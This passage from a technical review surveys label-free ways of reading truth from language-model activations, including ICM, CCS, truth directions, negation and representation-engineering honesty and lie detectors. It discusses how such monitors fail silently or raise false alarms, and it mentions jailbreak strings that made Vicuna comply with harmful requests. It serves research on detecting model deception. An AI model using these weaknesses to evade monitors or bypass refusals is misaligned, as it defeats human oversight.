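The first part is high when the labels follow one concept that the model recognises. Suppose the examples include "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests". If both have the label "True", each makes the other easier to predict. Labelling both "False" creates no contradiction either, but the model gives it a lower probability because it has learned what "True" means. ICM therefore doesn't have the sign problem of CCS.

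Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the algorithm builds one up:

1. Give eight random examples random labels.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model considers most likely after seeing the others.
3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, choose the consistent combination with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If it falls, keep the change only with a certain probability, which shrinks as the fall gets larger and the search goes on.
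5. Repeat, sometimes returning to examples that already have labels.

The third step is necessary because the score penalises contradictions only lightly. Wen and colleagues start with α = 50, so raising one label's probability from 0.50 to 0.53 adds almost 3 points, while a contradiction subtracts at most 2.

After the search, they fine-tune the model on its own labels. The table compares the result with CCS and with fine-tuning on labels from people or from the dataset. The GSM8K results use Llama 3.1 8B, and the others use the 70B model. The Alpaca task is to judge which of two responses is more helpful and harmless.

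| Dataset | CCS | ICM | Fine-tuning on supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Alpaca | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

Wen and colleagues used labels to choose the best layer and sign for CCS. But CCS fits one direction in an unchanged model, whereas ICM gives the model many examples and then changes its weights. Because the comparison is between two whole procedures, it doesn't show that the ICM score is a better objective than the CCS loss.

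Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) examined where the gains come from. Prompts containing examples with *random* labels closed 53% to 93% of the gap between zero-shot answers and a prompt with many correctly labelled examples, so much of the benefit evidently comes from showing the model what the task looks like. The researchers also tried bootstrapped prompting, which uses the model's answers from one round as the solved examples in the next. With a rule that removes contradictions between rounds, it closed 83% to 100% of the gap. A probe based on the ICM idea did about as well as CCS, which suggests the ICM score alone doesn't explain the large differences in the table.

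They also report that leaked information about the true labels raises the TruthfulQA figure. The consistency rule for that dataset requires answers to the same question to share a label exactly when their true labels match, so if the model recognises one wrong answer, the rule can correct its labels for the others. The researchers used the same rule in their own experiments to keep the results comparable.

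Bootstrapping also needs much less compute. ICM recomputes the probabilities of all existing labels each time it adds one, so the compute it needs grows with the square of the number of examples. ICM took hours to label 256 examples with a 70B model on four high-end processors, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

Both methods have limits that resemble those of probes. In a test by Wen and colleagues, the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than chance, because this preference was not part of the model's concept of a good poem. Bootstrapping fills its prompts with equal numbers of "True" and "False" examples, which suits a balanced dataset. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to 30,000, fine-tuning on correct labels improved by about 10 points. The label-free methods gained less,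 usually nothing, and sometimes fell to between 50% and 55%.

There is better evidence for ICM than for CCS on tasks where a model outperforms people. Wen and colleagues tested ICM on identifying which of two blog posts a man had written. People were right 60% of the time and ICM about 80%, which matched training on the correct labels. But Shrivastava and colleagues got about 75% from the model's zero-shot answers alone, possibly because they used a different prompt format, so the ability may not have been hard to elicit.

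Another label-free signal is the model's uncertainty, but a model can be confident and wrong. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies when it answers the same question repeatedly. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that probes trained to predict semantic entropy failed to separate correct answers from incorrect ones, while probes trained on correctness labels succeeded. The mismatch was especially large on TruthfulQA, where models confidently repeat common misconceptions. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) tested eight label-free uncertainty scores on Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2 and found all of them close to chance on long answers.

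### Failures that nobody notices

Researchers found all of these failures by comparing predictions with known answers, which is impossible for questions that nobody can answer. Canavan and colleagues warn that a label-free method used on such questions could keep failing silently until the consequences become obvious. Their example is a probe meant to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways that people would not notice.

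The checks that need no labels give little protection here. A probe that tracks whether a professor agrees with an answer can have a low loss on new questions and give the same results from every random start, just as a good truth probe can. A user who reads the most extreme examples might recognise the professor's influence, but a political leaning in long technical documents would be harder to see.

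Unstable methods cause a related problem. When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published ICM code on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the algorithm had finished 256 examples. They could see where it should have stopped because they had the correct answers, but they considered it unfair to report the earlier figure, since a user without labels would not have known to stop there.

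Testing the method on easier questions with known answers catches some failures, such as a probe that sorts by length, but not a probe that behaves like the human simulator in the vault problem. A better test would use questions that people often get wrong but whose answers experts have established. Canavan and colleagues recommend testing new methods on datasets that reproduce the difficulties of the intended use, including imbalance and competing features. They add that a real task could contain difficulties nobody thought to include.

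Mallen and colleagues tried a different safeguard, which flags suspicious cases without trying to correct them. For each question, they collected the probe scores from all layers and measured how far this list lay from the lists for Alice's easy questions, relative to the usual spread of those lists. This distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an average AUROC of up to 0.95 for labelled probes, 0.90 for CCS and 0.91 for PCA.

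The detector may have been reacting partly to the name Bob, which never appeared in its reference data. On the three datasets where the model behaved almost the same under both names, the logistic regression scores still gave an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.85. On most of the other datasets the AUROC was close to 1, so the change in behaviour evidently mattered too. In practice, a user would also have to choose the distance at which to raise an alarm. If the reference data contains only easy questions, a strict threshold could flag truthful answers just because the questions are hard.

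## How far a truth direction carries over to other topics and phrasings

A probe is useful on new questions only if the model represents their truth along roughly the same direction as it does for the questions used to fit the probe. Most of the evidence for this comes from probes trained with labels. The five papers from 2026 discussed here list no journal or conference, so they are best treated as preprints without peer review.

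### Simple facts on unrelated topics

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, asked whether a model represents truth the same way across very different statements. They studied LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, using sets of simple statements that the models were very likely to understand. Each set had one topic and one template. One set gives the locations of cities, another translates Spanish words, and a third compares numbers, as in "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". Other sets negate statements with "not" or join two of them with "and" or "or".

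In the two larger models, the top two principal components of these sets separated true statements from false ones. The directions of separation often agreed between sets, but not always. In the 13B model, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated along opposite directions, while in the 70B model they separated along the same one. The 7B model grouped these statements by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty".

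Marks and Tegmark attribute the opposite directions to features that correlate with truth in one dataset and with falsehood in another. One such feature is whether the first number is larger, which makes "larger than" statements true and "smaller than" statements false. For cities, the feature might be a close association between two names, such as Beijing and China. Training on both datasets should cancel these features, and it improved average accuracy on other datasets. In the two larger models, probes trained on both kinds of number comparison classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly. This held for logistic regression, difference in means, and CCS, which used opposite statements as its contrast pairs.

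### Why two good directions can differ

Logistic regression and difference in means can give different directions even when truth is perfectly linear. Suppose truth overlaps with an unrelated feature, as "cat" did with "happy" in the earlier example. Truth adds (1, 0) to a true statement's activation and (−1, 0) to a false one's. The other feature adds (1, 1) when present and (−1, −1) when absent.

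| Statement | Other feature | Activation | Score along (1, 0) | Score along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | present | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| true | absent | (0, −1) | 0 | 1 |
| false | present | (0, 1) | 0 | −1 |
| false | absent | (−2, −1) | −2 | −1 |

The true statements average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0), so the difference in means points along (1, 0), the direction in which the model adds truth. But classifying by this direction leaves two of the four statements on the boundary. Logistic regression tilts towards (1, −1), which is unaffected by the other feature and classifies all four correctly.

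Marks and Tegmark can also produce this tilt by multiplying the difference in means by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix. They do so only when the test and training statements come from the same set. On other sets they use the plain difference, because a tilt that cancels one feature in the training data may not suit data in which other features vary. The plain difference carried over about as well as logistic regression and CCS in the 13B and 70B models, but worse in the 7B model. It also had a stronger effect on the models' answers when the researchers added it to the activations.

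### Negation needs a second direction

A probe trained on affirmative sentences learns roughly g + q, the sum of the two vectors in the earlier table about Paris, so it can fail on negated sentences. If g points east and q points north on a map, with equal lengths, then true affirmative statements lie in the north-east and false ones in the south-west. True negated statements lie in the south-east and false ones in the north-west.

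The probe for g + q measures how far north-east a statement lies, so it gives both true and false negated statements a score of zero. A probe that measures only how far east a statement lies classifies the statements in all four corners correctly, but finding that direction requires negated statements in the training data.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, fitted this account to labelled statements on six topics, such as chemical symbols and the home countries of inventors. They approximate each activation as

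activation ≈ topic average + τg + τpq

where τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Least squares gives g and q directly. At layer 12 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, g separated true from false statements of both kinds with an AUROC of 0.98. On topics left out of the fitting, q scored close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on negated ones.

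They looked for further directions by running PCA on the average activations of true and false statements for each topic. Two components accounted for more than 60% of the variance, and adding German translations and statements with "and" or "or" didn't produce a third large component. In the raw activations, the same two components accounted for only about 10% of the variance, so an unsupervised method would have to distinguish them from much larger features. Smaller truth-related directions also remained: after the researchers removed g and q, a probe could still separate true from false city statements, but its direction no longer worked on other topics.

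#### The two directions change with depth

The relative lengths of g and q determine how the truth directions for affirmative and negated statements line up. These directions are 2(g + q) and 2(g − q). If g and q are perpendicular, the cosine between them is

(|g|² − |q|²) / (|g|² + |q|²)

It is close to −1 when q is much longer than g, 0 when their lengths are equal, and close to 1 when g is much longer. Marks and Tegmark saw this sequence in LLaMA-2-13B. The directions that separated true from false for city statements and for their negations were opposite in early layers, perpendicular further on, and the same in later layers. Poulis and colleagues therefore argue that the two equally important directions at layer 12 reflect a transitional stage in the model's processing, and that Bürger's team mistook this stage for a universal property. Their criticism doesn't undermine the explanation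 of the negation failure, but it suggests that a single direction may be enough in later layers.

Vicidomini found the same reversal in the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B. A direction fitted to affirmative facts had an AUROC of 0.981 on other affirmative facts and 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction reached 0.954 on negated facts. The cosine between the affirmative and negated truth directions was −0.415, so by the formula above, q is about 1.6 times as long as g.

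This can mislead variance methods. Vicidomini mixed affirmative and negated pairs of true and false sentences and ran the label-free method on their differences. The leading direction had a cosine of 0.959 with q and only 0.157 with g. The method had found the direction that reverses with "not", so it would have classified either the affirmative or the negated sentences backwards. Pairing each statement with its own negation avoids this problem, as the table about Paris showed.

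#### New topics and role-played lies

Bürger and colleagues built a classifier from g and a direction that separates affirmative from negated sentences, so it can apply a different threshold to each kind. They compared it with three other probes trained on the same simple statements.

| Test | Their classifier | Difference in means | Logistic regression | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements on a topic absent from training | 93.9% | 92.2% | 94.6% | 84.8% |
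| Lies and honest replies in role-play | 93.8% | 90.5% | 79% | 73% |

The role-play test used 26 scenarios, each with and without a reason to lie. In one scenario, a real-estate agent tells a buyer that he knows of no bug problem. The house has no infestation in one version of the prompt and hidden termites in the other. The two replies are almost the same, so a classifier that tells them apart must be using something the model computed from the context.

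Logistic regression was the best method on new topics but lost 16 points on the lies. It may have fit too closely to how features vary in short factual statements, as in the example with four activations. CCS also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 12 points on the lies.

The role-play result comes from 104 replies from one model. One of the researchers sorted all 208 replies by hand, and the test includes only those he considered unambiguous. Performance on evasive or half-true replies could be worse.

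### From facts to counting and arithmetic

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that probes trained on simple statements carry over to logical compounds and to question answering. It also reports that not every model has a consistent truth direction, and that more capable models have clearer ones, especially for negation. Poulis and colleagues read the question-answering results as weaker than those for compounds, and tested whether the number of steps needed to check a statement might explain the difference.

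At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on the locations of cities also worked on negated statements and on two facts joined by "and". It did much worse on counting statements, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by five names. A probe trained on counting statements with two cities still had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82. Scores already fell on lists of three, probably because a model can check two cities without counting.

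Probes trained on sums with one operation reached an average AUROC of 0.96 on city facts, but did poorly on sums with two or three operations. Adding an instruction to judge correctness before each statement raised the average on city facts to 1.0. It also raised probes trained on two operations, which had been weak on city facts, to 0.96. A meaningless sentence of the same length, "Green table running bright", had no such effect. In the Gemma models, instructions mainly helped probes trained on counting carry over to facts, so the benefit depends on the model family.

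The activations also show how much less prominent truth is in the harder tasks:

| Statement | Share of variance along its own truth direction |
|---|---|
| Location of one city | 17.0% |
| Locations of two cities, joined by "and" | 29.3% |
| Count over two cities | 3.3% |
| Count over five cities | 1.1% |
| Sum with one operation | 1.0% |
| Sum with three operations | 0.5% |

These shares come from single statements. Contrast pairs remove some of the competing variation, so a label-free method that uses them would have an easier task. A method that favours prominent features is still likely to have more trouble with counting than with the locations of cities.

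Poulis and colleagues didn't check whether the models could answer the counting questions. If a model hasn't computed the count by the end of the sentence, no probe can read whether the stated count is right. Harder statements were also longer, which the researchers note as a possible confounder.

### How many dimensions correctness occupies

*The Confidence Manifold* tests how many dimensions work best for probes trained with labels on TruthfulQA, in 11 models from GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to Qwen2.5 (14 billion). It uses partial least squares to find the directions that vary most closely with the labels, then trains a probe on the first one, two, three or more of them. In every model, the probes did best with between two and eight dimensions. For GPT-2, AUROC peaked at 0.758 with three dimensions and fell to 0.621 with 32.

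The best number of dimensions depends partly on the size of the dataset, because with a fixed amount of labelled data, extra dimensions give a probe more noise to fit. A single dimension came within 0.07 of the peak in all 11 models. Assigning each answer to the class with the nearer average in this low-dimensional space came within 0.02 of more flexible methods. Correct and incorrect answers therefore differ mainly in their averages, and a single direction can capture that difference.

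In Vicidomini's comparison, the gap between the single label-free direction and the labelled probe was 0.051 on well-known facts and 0.062 on CounterFact, where the model could complete only 32% of the facts. He concludes that truth occupies more dimensions when the model knows less, but the 0.011 difference between these gaps is weak evidence for this, especially with only 45 pairs of well-known facts. On a mixture of CounterFact and TruthfulQA, the single direction scored 0.638 and the labelled probe 0.841. This much larger gap suggests that the best direction differs between the two datasets.

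#### Different datasets, different directions

In *The Confidence Manifold*, probes trained on TruthfulQA transferred poorly to other datasets. Their average AUROCs were 0.39 to 0.66 on SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER (0.5 is chance). On HaluEval, a dataset about hallucinations, they scored 0.18 to 0.47. A probe trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99, and its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.08 with the TruthfulQA direction.

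A cosine this small doesn't rule out a shared truth direction g. Suppose each dataset's probe direction is g plus a vector f specific to that dataset, where each f is three times as long as g and perpendicular to g and to the other f vectors. Any two probe directions then have a cosine of 0.10, even though both contain g. Averaging the directions from three datasets keeps g and shrinks the dataset-specific part, which raises the cosine with g from 0.32 to 0.50.

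Training on three datasets and testing on a fourth raised average AUROC from 0.39 to 0.81 in Mistral-7B and from 0.66 to 0.91 in Qwen2-7B, while GPT-2 stayed at 0.50. All the models with fewer than a billion parameters were base models and all the larger ones had instruction training, so the experiment can't separate the effect of size from that of instruction training.

### Choosing answers with fifty labelled questions

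Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, answer multiple-choice questions using a direction computed from labelled answers. They scale every activation to length one, then, for each of fifty questions, subtract the average activation of the wrong answers from that of the correct one. The direction is the average of these differences. For a new question, they project each option's activation onto the direction and choose the option with the highest score, so the model doesn't have to generate any text.

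They also tried subtracting the activation for an empty answer instead of those for the wrong answers. The table gives accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, alongside the accuracy of choosing the option whose words the model assigns the highest probability.

| Model | Most probable option | Correct minus empty answer | Correct minus wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35.0% | 26.1% | 44.7% |
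| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 41.0% | 35.1% | 61.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 44.4% | 27.6% | 66.5% |

The differences from an empty answer were more consistent across questions, but they gave lower accuracy than the models' own probabilities. They were consistent because each reflected the presence of an answer, whether right or wrong. Consistency across pairs is therefore a poor sign that a direction represents the intended concept.

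A direction fitted to TruthfulQA raised accuracy on that dataset from 28.7–39.5% to 72.1–81.2% across the five models. On ARC, using a hundred questions instead of fifty brought no improvement. But the method needs more than fifty labels, because the researchers chose the layer using a further set of labelled questions. The gains are smaller when the task is to judge one answer at a time, where the direction had an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for the answer's probability.

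Armstrong and colleagues compared directions from ARC, TruthfulQA and the general-knowledge test MMLU. The cosines between them were below 0.15 in the Qwen and Llama models for which they are reported, while in Gemma the directions were partly aligned. The ARC direction improved accuracy on related MMLU subjects by 6 to 20 points but didn't carry over to TruthfulQA. The researchers conclude that models represent several independent kinds of correctness. The cosines alone don't establish this, because directions that share a component can still be almost perpendicular, and noise from using only fifty questions lowers the cosines further. The failed transfer to TruthfulQA is better evidence that any shared component is too weak to be useful by itself.

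### Correct code and small edits

Researchers can change whether a program is correct without changing much else about it. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, fitted directions in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using correct and incorrect programs. They then used each direction to pick the one correct program out of four candidates, where guessing is right 25% of the time. The tasks came from HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and BigCodeBench, whose programs use external libraries.

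Difference in means generally beat PCA on both benchmarks, but no other setting was reliably better. On BigCodeBench, averaging the activations over the whole program worked best, with accuracies of 71% to 77% under a neutral prompt, compared with 48% to 54% for the last token alone. On HumanEval, the last token worked better.

An incorrect program written from scratch usually differs from the correct one in style as well as correctness. To isolate the error, the researchers changed one detail in copies of correct programs, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign, and kept the copies that failed the tests. For another training set, they had a language model rewrite these faulty copies, for example by renaming variables, and kept the rewrites that failed in the same way. The table gives average accuracies for difference in means.

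| Incorrect programs used for fitting | BigCodeBench, new faulty copies | BigCodeBench, one of four | HumanEval, new faulty copies | HumanEval, one of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failed attempts | – | 56.7% | – | 52.8% |
| Copies with one fault | 83.3% | 19.6% | 71.6% | 47.6% |
| The same, plus rewrites | 81.7% | 19.0% | 71.1% | 48.5% |

Adding the rewrites changed almost nothing, so the direction probably didn't depend on variable names and similar details. But on BigCodeBench, a direction that recognised faulty copies very well did worse than guessing when choosing among independent programs. This was partly due to the choice of layer, but even at the best layer this direction reached only 36.8%, compared with 61.6% for the direction fitted to independent attempts. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that spotting a fault in an altered copy is different from judging an independent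 program. A direction that responds to an unexpected symbol in otherwise ordinary code could produce this pattern, though they didn't test that explanation.

### Truth, plausibility, confidence or common belief

A direction that separates true from false statements might represent something that usually accompanies truth. The alternatives make different predictions only where they come apart from it:

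| What the direction might represent | Case that separates it from truth |
|---|---|
| How plausible or frequent the text is | "Paris is not in France", where the last word is likely but the statement is false |
| How confident the model is in an answer | A wrong answer that the model gives with confidence |
| What people commonly believe | A popular misconception |

Plausibility has received the most direct test. Marks and Tegmark found that a statement's truth correlated with the probability LLaMA-2-70B gave it at 0.85 for city statements, but at −0.63 for their negations. For Spanish translations, the figures were 0.95 and −0.89. A probe for plausibility should therefore reverse on negated statements. They trained one on 10,000 pieces of nonfactual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. It worked on the affirmative translations but did worse than chance on datasets where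 false statements were more probable. Since the better truth probes handled both kinds of statement, plausibility can't be all they detect. It is still a good candidate for what q represents, because inserting "not" also reverses how an association between two names relates to truth.

Frequency may still help explain how a truth direction forms. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer model on data in which true statements tended to appear together, as did false ones. The model first memorised individual facts, then learned to separate true from false linearly, which helped it predict later text. If large models learn similarly, the direction may partly represent whether a text comes from a reliable kind of source, which would match truth except where reliable sources are wrong.

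The evidence is mixed on whether probes detect more than the model's confidence. *The Confidence Manifold* compares probes with P(True), the probability the model gives when asked whether an answer is true. On the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, labelled probes reached AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.94 in four models, while P(True) reached only 0.44 to 0.64. CCS ranged from 0.54 in GPT-2 to 0.85 in Mistral-7B. But on SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER, P(True) reached 0.93 to 0.95 in Qwen2-7B, about the same as the probes. So on ordinary questions, probes may be detecting the same confidence that the model can express in its output.

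The probes were trained on TruthfulQA's own labels, so they could have learned how its correct answers are worded, which makes their advantage on that dataset less convincing. A probe that used only the length of the answer reached just 0.54, and the full probe kept an AUROC of 0.926 on paraphrases it hadn't seen. These checks make it less likely that the probes simply relied on wording, but they transferred poorly to other datasets, which suggests that much of what they learned was specific to TruthfulQA.

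Common belief is the hardest alternative to exclude. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their uncontroversial statements can't separate it from truth. The statements about city locations used in later work can't either. A more informative test is to train a probe on ordinary facts, where belief and truth agree, and apply it to misconceptions. A direction for common belief would fail on TruthfulQA, as the ARC direction did. But probes trained on TruthfulQA also failed on SciQ, where belief and truth mostly agree, so differences between the datasets could explain both failures. Training on several sets of ordinary facts before testing on misconceptions would help separate the two explanations. The joint-training averages in *The Confidence Manifold* don't settle the question because they cover only SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER.

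## Reading concepts other than truth

Truth suits label-free methods because a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Honesty, happiness and harmfulness have no rule that simple, so researchers have to write inputs that evoke the concept they want to read. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) developed this approach into a general method for reading and changing high-level concepts in a model's activations. They modelled it on brain imaging, in which scientists record patterns of activity while someone performs a task, without tracing individual neurons.

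### Linear artificial tomography

The reading half of the recipe is linear artificial tomography (LAT):

1. Write the inputs. For a concept such as truthfulness, the researcher puts many different answers into one template, which ends with the unfinished sentence "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is". For something the model does, such as lying, the researcher gives it the same task twice with opposite instructions.
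2. Record activations. For a concept, Zou and colleagues usually read the last token of the template. In encoders they read the word that names the concept. For something the model does, they read every token of its reply.
3. Form pairs, subtract one activation from the other, normalise the differences and run PCA on them. The first component is the "reading vector".
4. Choose the sign of the vector with labels.
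5. Score new text by projecting its activations onto the vector.

Between 5 and 128 pairs are usually enough, and the pairs for a concept can be random. If half the answers are true, about half of all random pairs contain one true and one false answer. These pairs produce the large differences along a truth direction, and the rest add only noise. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) describes the third step as either PCA or a supervised probe, so a method called LAT may or may not use labels in the fitting.

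#### Honesty, from prompt to score

For honesty, Zou and colleagues take a true statement, such as "The Earth orbits the Sun", and present it as the model's reply to two requests. One begins "Pretend you're an honest person making statements about the world", and the other replaces "an honest" with "a dishonest". The reply is the same both times, so each of its tokens yields a pair of activations that differ only because of the request.

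Suppose activations had two numbers, the second of which represents honesty. The table shows four pairs.

| Pair | Honest minus dishonest | Minus the average | Every second pair reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.3, 2.1) | (0.3, 0.1) | (0.3, 2.1) |
| 2 | (0.3, 1.9) | (0.3, −0.1) | (−0.3, −1.9) |
| 3 | (−0.3, 2.1) | (−0.3, 0.1) | (−0.3, 2.1) |
| 4 | (−0.3, 1.9) | (−0.3, −0.1) | (0.3, −1.9) |

Standard PCA subtracts the average before finding the direction of greatest variance. Here the average difference is (0, 2), which is the honesty signal. After subtraction, the differences vary more along the first axis (0.09) than along the second (0.01), so PCA would return the wrong direction. Zou and colleagues therefore reverse every second pair. The average falls to (0, 0.1), the variance along the second axis rises to 4, and PCA returns that axis.

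PCA could return the direction as (0, 1) or (0, −1). The researcher knows which request produced each activation and picks the sign that gives the honest activations higher scores, here (0, 1). To score a new token with activation (5, 0.5), the researcher subtracts the average of the training activations, say (4, 2), and projects the result, (1, −1.5), onto (0, 1). The score is −1.5, which puts the token on the dishonest side.

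#### The supervision in the instructions

Zou and colleagues call this procedure unsupervised because nobody labels the statements, but the two requests supply a label for every activation. With those labels, a researcher could skip PCA and compute the difference in means, which in the table is (0, 2) and already points in the right direction. The researcher gets these labels without extra work or any knowledge of astronomy, but they record what the researcher asked for, not whether the model then represents itself as lying. The honesty experiment also used only true statements from an existing dataset, and someone had to know which statements were true to select them.

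Concepts other than truth needed more human input. For harmfulness, the researchers paired a harmful instruction with a harmless one. For power, they found that vectors generalized better when the pairs were built from human rankings of how much power each scenario involves. They also used labelled examples to choose which layer to use.

### Results for truthfulness

TruthfulQA has a multiple-choice version with one true answer per question. Zou and colleagues compared three ways to choose an answer with LLaMA-2-Chat models: taking the answer whose words the model gives the highest probability, asking the model to rate each answer's truthfulness on a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high", and LAT. They fitted LAT to three small sets of examples, none from TruthfulQA itself. The first set had fifty answers to school science questions from ARC. The second had five examples written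 by the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model. The third used six sample questions that accompany TruthfulQA, each with an added false answer.

| Way of choosing | 7B model | 13B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable answer | 31.0% | 35.9% | 29.9% |
| Model's own rating | 32.2% | 50.3% | 59.2% |
| LAT fitted to ARC | 55.0% | 49.6% | 65.9% |
| LAT fitted to generated examples | 58.9% | 53.1% | 69.8% |
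| LAT fitted to sample questions | 58.2% | 54.2% | 69.8% |

The paper concludes that the models often give answers they internally represent as untruthful, and calls this dishonesty. The 70B model's own ratings weaken that interpretation, because asking it for a rating closes about three quarters of the gap between the most probable answer and the best LAT result. The most probable answer reflects what people tend to write, so a model that predicts a common misconception has not necessarily asserted it. The evidence for LAT is stronger in the 7B model, whose ratings were hardly better than its most probable answers, while LAT reached 55% to 59%.

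A direction from ARC worked fairly well on TruthfulQA here, although Armstrong and colleagues later found that theirs did not transfer. The template may partly explain the difference, since Poulis and colleagues found that an instruction to judge correctness helped probes transfer. Accuracy also depended on the layer. On the 13B model with the sample questions, it was 54.2% at the layer the researchers had chosen beforehand and 64.2% at the layer that turned out best.

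On five ordinary question-answering benchmarks, LAT scored on average 0.8 to 10.8 points higher than LLaMA-2 models did when shown the same examples in the prompt. The smallest gain was on CommonsenseQA, where the 70B model did better with the prompt. Zou and colleagues report that a small fraction of runs did much worse than average because the few random examples happened to differ in some superficial feature, which PCA found instead.

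"Representation Engineering" also reports that LAT beat CCS on the encoder DeBERTa by 82% to 69% over six datasets, and by 90% to 61% on COPA. Its CCS figures come from the 2022 paper, so the two methods differ in their prompts and in the token they read as well as in the fitting. PCA and CCS performed about equally on the same pairs in 2022, so most of the gain probably comes from the new prompts and token.

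The choice of token also affected how much a misleading remark lowered LAT's accuracy. The researchers added a randomly chosen opinion about how truthful the answer was and an invitation to disagree. On TruthfulQA with the 13B model, LAT's accuracy at the last token fell from 49.7% to 37.8%, and that of the model's own ratings fell from 50.3% to 39.5%. At the middle token of "truthfulness", six tokens earlier, LAT stayed at 50.6%. This fits the earlier evidence that activations close to the output share its errors, though here the distance is in tokens rather than layers.

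### What the honesty vector detects

The honesty vector predicted with over 90% accuracy whether the prompt for a held-out statement had asked for honesty or dishonesty. This is a weak test of honesty, because a direction that only detected the word "dishonest" earlier in the prompt would pass it, as would a direction that represented playing a disreputable character.

Zou and colleagues therefore looked at replies written without either instruction. In one, the model admits to having copied a friend's homework, and in the other it tells the police that a killing was self-defence. The second reply showed much more dishonest activity across layers and tokens. But it is also about a killing, so a direction for violence or serious wrongdoing could produce the same pattern. The termite scenario from Bürger and colleagues' role-play test avoids this problem because its two replies are almost the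 same.

The researchers also built a lie detector that reverses the honesty scores and adds them up over the 20 middle layers. They tested it on a story in which a student has thrown out the teacher's gradebook and can now claim any grade. The model first replies truthfully that it received a D−, then says it may be tempting to lie and "say that I did better". The detector flagged that phrase, although the model was recommending honesty. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the detector picks up thinking about lying as well as actual lying. Their immorality indicator similarly responded to "use the gun" in harmless text. A monitor built this way would raise false alarms whenever a model discusses ethics.

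#### Other concepts and their pairs

The same method was 81% accurate for utility (which of two situations is more pleasant), 85% for morality, 72.5% for power, 92.6% for probability and 90.7% for risk. Accuracy on utility fell sharply when the researchers gave the model only the scenario, without the template. So asking about the concept can make it prominent, though Canavan and colleagues found that naming factual correctness in the prompt did not stop probes from tracking political leaning.

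Each of these numbers depends on what else separates the examples. The harmfulness vector came from 64 harmful instructions in one dataset and 64 harmless ones in another. It stayed over 90% accurate when the researchers appended strings designed to bypass Vicuna-13B's refusals, and they conclude that the model still represented the requests as harmful while complying with them. But the two datasets probably also differ in style and length. Appending a string would leave those differences in place, so a direction that tracked style could have stayed just as accurate.

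Another vector was meant to detect memorised text. It separated famous quotations from ones GPT-4 had invented, and also worked on the openings of famous books. But GPT-4 wrote the comparison texts in both cases, so the vector may partly detect GPT-4's style. For emotions, the researchers had GPT-4 write over 1,200 short scenarios that evoke an emotion without naming it, such as finding a worm in an apple for disgust. This rules out emotion words as the signal, although the topics still differ between emotions.

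### Ranking items

Some concepts, such as size, come in degrees, and comparisons between degrees follow logical rules. If Russia is larger than Canada and Canada is larger than China, then Russia is larger than China. *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models* (Stoehr, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) extended CCS to such rankings. A list of eight items provides 28 pairs to train on, so the probe doesn't need a collection of separate questions.

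The direct way to rank items is to ask whether item A exceeds item B, append "Yes" and "No", and run ordinary CCS. Ten items require 90 comparisons if both orders count, and the answers can be circular, with A exceeding B, B exceeding C and C exceeding A. Stoehr and colleagues therefore also run each item through the model separately, with a prompt such as "The size of Canada is" followed by a blank. The probe gives each item one score, so the items can always be put in order.

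Their margin loss asks any two items to have scores at least m apart, in either direction. For scores a and b, the published formula simplifies to

margin loss = max(0, m − |a − b|)

Their triplet loss takes a third item with score c and asks it to lie closer to one of the other two than to the other, again by at least m:

triplet loss = max(0, m − | |c − a| − |c − b| |)

Suppose three countries score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and m is 0.2. Every gap is at least 0.4, so the margin loss is zero. The triplet loss is also zero when the third item is at either end, but it is 0.2 when the third item is in the middle, equally far from the other two. Moving the middle score to 0.6 changes those distances to 0.3 and 0.5 and removes the penalty.

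Neither loss contains any information about size. Giving the same three scores to the countries in a different order leaves both losses unchanged, just as CCS can reach zero loss on any yes-no feature. The linear probe and the prompt therefore have to make size the feature along which the activations spread out most.

A third loss is computed over the whole list at once. The probe estimates whether each item's rank is at least 1, at least 2 and so on, using the same weights but a different bias for each threshold. In a correct ranking of four items, four have a rank of at least 1, three of at least 2, two of at least 3 and one of at least 4. The consistency part of the loss therefore pushes the probe's totals across items for these thresholds towards 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the confidence part pushes each estimate towards 0 or 1. Together, they prevent the probe from giving every item the same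 rank.

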